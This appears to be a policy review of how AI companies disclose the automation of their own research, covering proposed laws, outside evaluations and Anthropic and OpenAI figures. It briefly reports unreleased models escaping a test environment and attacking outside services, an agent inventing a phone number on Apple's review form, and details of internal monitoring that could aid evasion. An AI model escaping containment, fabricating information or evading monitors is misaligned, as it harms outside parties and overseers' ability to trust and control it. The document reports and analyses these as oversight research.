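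Toner and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that SB 53 and the EU code do little to reveal the team's indicators of research automation. The texts support this, though the EU code's description of past use is a partial exception. Toner and colleagues did not mention the RAISE Act, but its rules on internal use are so close to California's that the same conclusion applies. In an August 2026 report for the Institute for Progress, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires any disclosure specific to automated research.

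In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. According to the Institute for Progress, neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. The laws do require companies to report critical safety incidents during internal use, so whether they cover an event like this depends on which incidents count as critical.

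Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single standard for the risk reports that all three sets of existing rules require. Whenever a company began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a new report arguing that this use was safe. It would share evidence about threats from its own employees mainly with regulators, in confidence.

### Proposals from 2026

Fist and colleagues wrote the Institute for Progress report in response to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to "pace" automated AI development. They found some evidence that companies were approaching full automation of AI research, but much less evidence about how far this would accelerate progress or how dangerous it would be. They therefore looked for policies that would be worthwhile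 whether AI progress is slow or fast.

Their 23 recommendations had to meet five criteria. Each should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should not slow the spread of existing AI. It should have few downsides or clear benefits even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely. It should not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. The recommendations range from biosecurity and chip exports to technology for verifying international agreements.

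The first two concern disclosure, one mostly about research speed and the other mostly about safety. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish a great deal about research automation, including changes in their research staff, the tasks they delegate to AI, how often people check the results, and what is driving progress. They do not want the law to require this. They do want Congress to require disclosure about risk management, incidents and the principles that companies train models to follow, and to strengthen whistleblower protections.

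Their criteria may explain why they don't propose a legal duty to publish figures on research automation, since a regulator would have to define and check them. But their alternative is rather weak, because it relies on employees to persuade company leaders to publish more, when by their own account companies disclose most of this information in a limited way or not at all. Companies have been open about their research before, though they have much more at stake commercially now. In 2020 OpenAI published detailed information on the design and training of GPT-3, and in 2022 Google published detailed findings on how computing power, data and model design affect performance.

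The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) takes nearly the opposite approach in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its August 2026 blueprint for federal law. The blueprint would require large developers to report every quarter on the automation of their research. The reports would use metrics that an auditor could check and would describe the state of human oversight. A company would have to report any material change within four business days. The reports would stay confidential, and the public would see only an annual industry-wide summary.

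ARI would apply these rules to companies that had started training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Only the largest training runs reach that scale today. The government could order an examination if it suspected a problem. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

Several federal bills would require some of the same disclosures. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, resembles the state laws. It would require companies to publish their safety frameworks, send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks of internal use, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, goes further on automation. According to the Institute for Progress, it would require companies to report an internal model that had shown, without prompting,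 that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. Such a report would disclose what the model could do, but not how much the company was using it for that research.

| Proposal | Information on research automation | Recipient | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | The 14 metrics | Mixed; the most sensitive ones go to governments in confidence | Not specified |
| Charnock and colleagues | Tasks, autonomy, human review and use of computing power | The public in summary; auditors and regulators in detail | Not specified, but companies could use it for reports the law already requires |
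| Institute for Progress | Staff, computing power, delegated tasks and causes of progress | Mainly the public | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Internal models able to speed up or automate AI research | Government | Yes |
| ARI | Auditable metrics and the state of human oversight | Government each quarter; the public in a yearly summary | Yes |

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

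### Whether the law should require disclosure

The first argument for a legal duty to report is that companies' voluntary disclosures are patchy and selective. Kwon and Casper compare AI with industries where regulators do not rely on voluntary disclosure. Nuclear power stations have inspectors on site, and pharmaceutical companies submit their trial plans before testing a drug.

Some CSET workshop participants who had worked in government praised companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal duties could discourage such sharing. A researcher who now answers an official's question over the phone might have to ask the company's lawyers first, who would probably prefer to release only what the law required. A law could also specify metrics that soon became outdated.

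This is a serious concern for officials, who might lose more information from informal conversations than they gain from required reports. It matters less to the public, who do not hear those conversations. Some evidence also suggests that informal or voluntary access can continue after legislation passes. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2026, after SB 53 had become law, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR examine their strongest internal models for a joint risk assessment. But SB 53 requires little, so this doesn't show how companies would react to something like ARI's quarterly reports.

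The danger of outdated metrics is easier to avoid. Congress could require companies to report on research automation and let an agency choose and revise the metrics. The agency would need people who understood AI research. The Institute for Progress recommends giving the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. It also recommends letting the center place staff inside AI companies, which might preserve some of the informal contact.

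A duty to publish unwelcome findings could also discourage companies from looking for them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest confidential reviews, which would give companies less reason to fear answering honestly. Another remedy would be to specify what companies must measure. A company required to count how often AI tried to subvert its research couldn't justify having no figures by keeping no records, although it could still make little effort to detect such attempts.

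No reporting rule would guarantee accurate figures. Chan and colleagues point out that a company afraid of regulation might understate how far it had automated its research. They suggest that outside organisations could run the staff surveys or check companies' results. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead because published safety claims leave a written record that regulators can use against them. That argument is weaker for research speed, because an accident may expose a false claim about a safeguard, but an outsider would struggle to show that a reported twofold speed-up was really threefold.

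The reporting burden on companies seems manageable. Charnock and colleagues expect most of it to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up a procedure. They suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company significantly changes how it uses its models. Reports tied to a model's release would be more convenient but would leave out research not directly connected to that model.

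### Whether the public should see it

The most common objection to public reports is that they could expose trade secrets. If a company reported how it divides its computing power, competitors could learn long before release that it had begun training a new model. A detailed account of where the company uses AI could give them ideas for their own research. Details of its monitoring could also help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid detection.

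Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and send the details to regulators or trusted auditors. A company could say publicly that it used AI to generate training data without describing how. It could also wait a short time before revealing which of its models were related. These measures work fairly well for safety information, because readers can learn that outsiders have tested a safeguard without learning how to defeat it. Sharing details with an auditor can also help the company. For example, METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

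Research speed is harder to publish safely. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to automated research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore want companies to report such figures privately if publishing a summary would encourage a race. The objection to publishing is strongest when one company has begun to accelerate, which is the situation that most worries the fast-takeoff camp and the one in which the public has most reason to know.

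Fist and colleagues think these concerns are manageable. They believe most leading companies in the US and China already understand the general science, so publishing it would hardly change who is ahead. They argue that facts about a particular company's research automation are important enough to the public to disclose despite their commercial sensitivity. They make an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign competitors do not have.

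This reply is more convincing about foreign competitors than about a domestic race. A Chinese company would not learn how to train a better model by reading that an American company's research had sped up threefold. It might still conclude that it was falling behind and put more resources into automation.

Publishing industry-wide averages would reduce both problems, and Chan and colleagues suggest it for some sensitive metrics. But an average can hide one company pulling ahead. If one company had a research speed-up of 10 and four others had 1.5, the average would be 3.2. A reader would not know whether all five companies were making moderate progress or one was approaching the middle of the *AI 2027* scenario. ARI's annual summary would have the same weakness, and it would also arrive late in a scenario like *AI 2027*, where the research speed-up rises from 10 to 50 between June and September.

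Under ARI's plan, the government would receive confidential reports sooner, especially with a deadline of four business days for material changes. But only the companies and a few officials might still know about a system able to change the world, which was Ball and Kokotajlo's original worry. Toner and colleagues mention a compromise in which the government receives the details and the public receives a more general account. This would work best if the public account included a figure for each company, even a rough one such as "below 2" or "between 2 and 5".

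### What each camp has supported in print

Both camps support a legal duty to disclose safety measures. The joint statement proposes one, and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. The joint statement also calls for information about research speed to reach the public quickly, but does not say that the law should require this. Its position is closer to the Institute for Progress's than to ARI's because it makes safety disclosure compulsory and, for other information, prioritizes informing the public over informing the government.

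Two members of the fast-takeoff camp have contributed to the work on metrics. Larsen co-wrote the CSET report, and Lifland took part in a workshop and survey that informed the metrics of Chan and colleagues. Neither role commits them to supporting a particular law. The CSET report presents voluntary and mandatory disclosure as options, and according to the report, the workshop did not settle on strong policy recommendations. *AI 2040*, which comes from the fast-takeoff camp, contains a far more demanding transparency plan, but it represents only that camp's views.

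Analysts who expect slow diffusion have said less about specific metrics for AI companies. Narayanan supported the access to company data that Cotra described, but he did not say whether companies should have to publish the data or could give it to officials in confidence.

The joint statement, the CSET report and the metrics of Chan and colleagues all appeared before the summer of 2026, so none of them addresses ARI's blueprint or the Institute for Progress's recommendations. The camps might agree on more than disclosure if the government set thresholds for dangerous research automation in advance, as the Institute for Progress recommends. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. Someone who thinks AI will never reach such a threshold gives up little by accepting it, and the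 slow-diffusion camp already favours wider use of AI. But a threshold is useful only if somebody outside the company can tell when research has crossed it, and the Institute for Progress would leave companies to decide whether to disclose the figures that could show this.

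## What outside researchers could measure without company data, 2025 and 2026

Existing laws make AI companies reveal very little about how far they have automated their research. Without company data, outside researchers in 2025 and 2026 tested released models and measured how much AI helped programmers at other organisations. They learned a good deal about released models and ordinary workplaces, but very little about the speed of research inside AI companies.

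### CRUX and the app test

Kapoor, Narayanan and 15 other researchers launched CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) in April 2026 to test AI agents regularly on long, realistic tasks. The group includes Toner and Newman. The joint statement had said that its authors were working on some metrics together, but none of the *AI 2027* authors is among the 17 people who wrote CRUX's first paper. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Greenblatt took part in conversations that informed the project.

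*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, explains why they wanted an alternative to benchmarks. A benchmark task has to be precise enough for a computer to score, and developers can train a model on any task that precise, so scores may overstate what the model can do elsewhere. Scores can also be too low, for example when an agent fails only because a CAPTCHA blocks it.

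An open-world evaluation gives an agent a real task that might take a person days or weeks. Researchers run the task once or a few times, help the agent past incidental obstacles, and read its logs closely to see how the agent worked. They want to know the most an agent can do under good conditions, because agents may soon be able to do the same work more cheaply and reliably.

Other researchers can't easily reproduce a result obtained with this approach, and they can't tell from a single run which of two models is better. When humans help the agent, it is harder to tell what the agent achieved alone. The logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so even careful readers may miss something.

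For the first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers were less interested in the code than in the other steps, which include signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and satisfying its reviewers. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate a computer. In 45 minutes it wrote a breathing-exercise app, published the policy and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on having the agent keep checking whether Apple had replied.

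The agent made two errors. It couldn't find login details that the team had given it, so a person had to step in. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for the real one, and Apple approved the app anyway. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the experiment four weeks before they published it, because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps.

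Both camps could find some support in this result. The agent got through an outside institution's procedures almost unaided, which suggests that paperwork alone won't hold AI back for long. But the app, which took 45 minutes to make, took ten days to reach customers because people at Apple had to approve it. The app was also very simple, and Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the test did not show how the agent would have handled them.

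### Agents' attempts at unpublished research

In July 2026 the CRUX team reported a test of how well AI agents do AI research, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team gave agents the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agents therefore could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. Researchers who had written the papers, and so had already spent months on the same questions, graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

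The design avoids two weaknesses of earlier tests. Tests with automatic scoring leave out much of what researchers do, such as choosing hypotheses and deciding when to give up on one. Some developers have instead sent AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review, but a developer can submit many papers and report only the accepted ones. Conference review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

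One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, by changing the numbers it learned in training. The other was how to build a detector that warns when changes in the data have made a model that predicts from tables less accurate. The original authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

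Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credit for the computing its experiments needed. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents and get AI reviews of its drafts.

Both papers failed clearly. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the detector paper 1. The agents did manage all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Their first hypotheses also resembled the original authors' own early ideas. They went wrong later, and the logs revealed five recurring failures:

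- They misjudged what a publishable paper requires. They tested ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them too soon. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
- They responded uncreatively to problems. In fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and they mostly reacted by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.
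- They did not start again when an approach failed. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to argue that no such detector could exist.
- They managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their model budget, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline.
- They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a full review.

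Kirgis and colleagues then gave the detector question to a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, to test whether Opus or OpenClaw had caused the failures. The new agent repeated nearly all of them. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. But it found and used real data that had changed over time, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

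The AI reviewers did better than the agents they reviewed. They noticed many of the faults that the human experts considered most serious, but listed them among so many minor complaints that the agents gave them no special weight. If AI can reliably recognise good research, companies could use its judgements to train models to produce it, and the agents' weaknesses might not last. We can't tell from this test whether it can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

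### How much two papers can show

Two questions are a very small sample of AI research. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the agents'. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Those doubts could have affected which questions the team chose and how it read the logs.

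Bias probably does not explain the low grades, since the agents' own reviewer never accepted the papers either. Bias could matter more in the choice of questions. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much progress at leading AI companies comes from open-ended research and how much from raising a measurable score. Agents are already much better at the second, and in one experiment they beat a human baseline for training a small language model quickly. If companies can make most of their progress by raising measurable scores, the agents' poor judgement may delay automation less than the two rejections suggest.

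The result also fits both camps' forecasts. *AI 2027* forecasts that coding will be automated well before research taste, which implies an intermediate stage when agents can run experiments but not choose them well. Someone who expects a lasting bottleneck would point to the same failures. Repeating the test with newer models would show whether judgement is improving, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to do so with more papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out too late for the first round.

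### Developers who felt faster than they were

Researchers can also compare people's work with and without AI. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers choose tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (plausible range 2 to 39 percent), but the developers thought, on average, that AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time.

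METR (2026) reported in February that it no longer found a slowdown in a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and 47 new developers finished 4 percent faster. Both results are also consistent with no effect, but METR thinks both probably understate the benefit.

Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join METR's trial, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Some of the remaining developers ran several agents at once and struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

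Cotra had imagined AI companies running trials like these on their own staff. A company could require them to take part, but it would have to accept slower work from those without AI, and it would have the same trouble timing people who do several things at once.

Surveys are much easier, and Chan and colleagues rate them among the easiest metrics for companies to collect and publish. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. These measures can differ because people can save a lot of time on unimportant tasks.

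Even the lower estimates may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in two or more answers. It could examine the public work of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. The sample was also unrepresentative, because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied.

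A company's statement that its researchers feel three times as productive would therefore be weak evidence of how much its research has sped up. Readers would need to know whether the survey measured speed or value, who answered it and how many people didn't. They can't correct the result by subtracting the 40-point error found in 2025, because the error may have changed along with the tools. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge it more accurately than individual employees.

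Estimating time savings from records of people's work with AI takes less effort than running a trial. A METR researcher analyzed 5,305 records of sessions that seven colleagues held in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researcher used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. From these estimates, METR (2026) put the time savings at between 1.5 and 13 times, depending on the person.

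METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit, partly because the records omit everything people did without Claude Code, such as attending meetings. The METR researcher would like AI companies to analyse their own records in the same way and publish the results. Those results would still be estimates, but they would not depend on employees' memories or beliefs.

### Twice the pull requests at one firm

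Counting finished work avoids relying on people's impressions. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) counted pull requests at a mid-sized software company. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before accepting. The company gave the researchers its records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025 its chief technology officer had told engineers to double the number of accepted pull requests per person within a year. In April 2026 the average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

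That ratio includes everything else that changed at the company. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods gave an average gain from starting to use AI of only 14 and 18 percent, though He and colleagues think those methods miss part of an effect that grows with experience.

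By then the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI, yet the main estimate of the gain in output was less than 50 percent.

Developers can also meet a numerical target without producing more, for example by splitting one change into several. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But they didn't measure how useful the additional code was. Bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole, and the records don't show whether those bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

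The count also didn't show a large change in oversight. The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a reviewer's comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review grew from 19 to 84 percent. Engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not against slower damage. An AI company that reported rising output without its review figures could therefore leave out the change that matters most for safety.

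The company had favourable conditions, with no limit on employees' use of AI tools and plenty of new software to work on. In parts of its code created since 2022, AI raised output by 44 percent. In older parts, the gain was 12 percent and could have been due to chance. AI companies probably have similar advantages, but the study measured only ordinary software development, which is just part of their work.

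### What stays inside AI companies

Outside tests can show a lower limit on what an AI company can do with AI. If an agent publishes an app for an outside researcher, the company that made the model can presumably get the same result, and it may succeed with a better model even where the outside test fails. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and Anthropic had deliberately limited another model, Fable 5, in advanced AI research. The version outsiders can test may therefore be weaker at the work they most want to measure.

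A company may also have better tools. Kirgis and colleagues ran their agents with OpenClaw, which is general-purpose software, and a fault in it forced them to restart one agent's session 14 times and the other's five. They don't think this changed the results, but two thirds of the collaborators they surveyed thought limits in the software might explain a failed run. A company's engineers can build software around their own model and research, and train the model to use it.

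Even full access to a model and its tools would not reveal how fast a company's research is going, because that also depends on how the company uses them. In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page safety document OpenAI published for the model doesn't mention this. Outsiders can't learn from testing GPT-5.6 Sol whether the claim is true, or whether the time saved made the next model arrive sooner. A study by He and colleagues could estimate AI's effect at one software company only because the company gave them 28 months of its records.

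## Figures companies have published on their own use of AI, from June 2026

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised in May 2026 to publish more detailed information about how AI had sped up its own work. Anthropic released figures in June, and OpenAI followed in September. Most of these figures describe how much work AI does or how well it performs particular tasks, and they give much less information about how much AI has sped up research. METR produced the fullest estimate of this speed-up. It examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

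### How much work AI does

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts only lines it can trace to Claude. The true share is probably higher, because the tracing has gaps and some of the other lines come from automatic tools, not people. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

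The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the code did jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that coding agents had still more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Other METR staff have given reasons to doubt that it was.

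OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports spending and running time instead. In mid-August, the median member of its research organisation, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI a day. The top tenth used more than $7,000. These amounts are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, not its own costs. For each eight-hour day people worked, agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the people's.

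eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A day an agent spends on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as a day spent on a successful one.

Anthropic published comparable data in an October study of its own workforce. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reported that Anthropic's agents began running for more hours than its employees worked in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees themselves directed ran for six times as many hours as those employees worked. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian account of the study, warns that running time is not the same as useful work. The study also found that the share of junior staff among Anthropic's technical hires fell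 from 27 to 9 percent between January 2025 and June 2026. The company was growing and reorganising over the same period, so the study can't show that AI caused the fall.

The October study also covers work outside research. Anthropic's lawyers processed more contracts, its accounts staff processed more invoices and its salespeople closed more deals. These findings are closer to the evidence Narayanan told Cotra would change his mind, but higher output doesn't show that Anthropic has given AI authority over this work.

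### How well AI does it

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code has to pass the same checks as the old. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

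The size of the 52-fold speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and it doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its own models 52 times as fast. Anthropic advises readers to compare the models with one another and with the human researcher. That comparison is good evidence that Claude has become very strong at raising a score on a fixed measure, but it doesn't test the judgement that agents lacked when Kirgis and colleagues gave them unpublished research questions.

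Anthropic tested judgement separately. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions where a researcher took a wrong turn, showed its models only what had happened before each one, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the answer of Anthropic's best model 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' answers only about 20 percent of the time. Newer models are getting better at this, but the test doesn't show that they choose better than researchers in general.

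In a third experiment, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure was how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

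OpenAI's main claim is that it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that handles clearly specified research tasks under human direction and can complete some tasks that would take an experienced researcher a few days. The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed, so outsiders could not check the claim even with access to the system.

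OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure counts brief clarifications as well as interventions that rescued the task. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

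Agents at OpenAI did very little high-level planning, measured by the amount of text they produced for it. This measure probably understates their role, because recommending an experiment takes far fewer words than programming one. Even so, OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, develops a solution and puts it into use without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as the level where Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task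 from a general instruction while a person supervises.

Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 percent in March, which would make the rise slightly faster.

The word "leads" could give readers the wrong idea, because a person still chooses the task and supervises it. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, and its own models did the rating. A model might overstate Claude's contribution, and the documents leave out unrecorded discussions and decisions. If the model made the same errors every month, they would affect the level of the index more than its trend. But the index could rise simply because employees wrote more about the work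 they gave to Claude.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by year's end. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Six months is a short period to extrapolate from, especially if the remaining tasks are harder to automate.

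Anthropic published figures on oversight with the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. A monitoring system checked every action before an agent could carry it out. It made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system, which looked for problems afterwards, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, were passed to people to read.

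Mint also reports that, in one week of July, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI was driving, the share was about 12 percent. Anthropic called these figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capabilities equally, the company counted it as capability work.

### How much faster the research is going

Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic range from less than 2 to about 12, largely because they compare different things:

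| Estimate | Speed-up | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Poll of research staff, March 2026 | 4 | A person's output with AI and without it |
| Informal staff polls, October 2026 | About 12 | A person's output with AI and without it |
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 | The company's research with AI and without it |
| Anthropic's report on its model Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Recent and earlier growth in the models' test scores |
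| METR, November 2026 | 1.9 | The same, including more unreleased models |

The highest figures are the least reliable. In the March poll, the median estimate among 130 employees was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if every technical employee could work four times as fast, including in meetings. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely.

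By October, Anthropic employees using the newest internal model reported a roughly 12-fold gain in Slack polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* said this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. The sample was small, and METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

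In a public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this than before, because its models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a private version that METR later saw. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from one of the main indicators in the private version that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

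The difference is small, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. The public report gave readers little reason to suspect this. METR concluded that it "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

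In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the research speed-up at a factor of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. That minimum is much lower than the gains employees reported for themselves, and it doesn't establish that research had doubled in speed.

METR published its own estimate on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025 on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. They improved 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

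Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The index also mainly covers tasks with clear answers, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. After weighing all its evidence, METR settled on a factor of about 2 for well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

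METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably contributed heavily in late 2025. This attribution is harder to assess than the acceleration, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions from the published version.

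According to Mowshowitz, METR's researchers had not expected to find much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR is therefore less likely to have found acceleration because it was looking for it. Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had apparently already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

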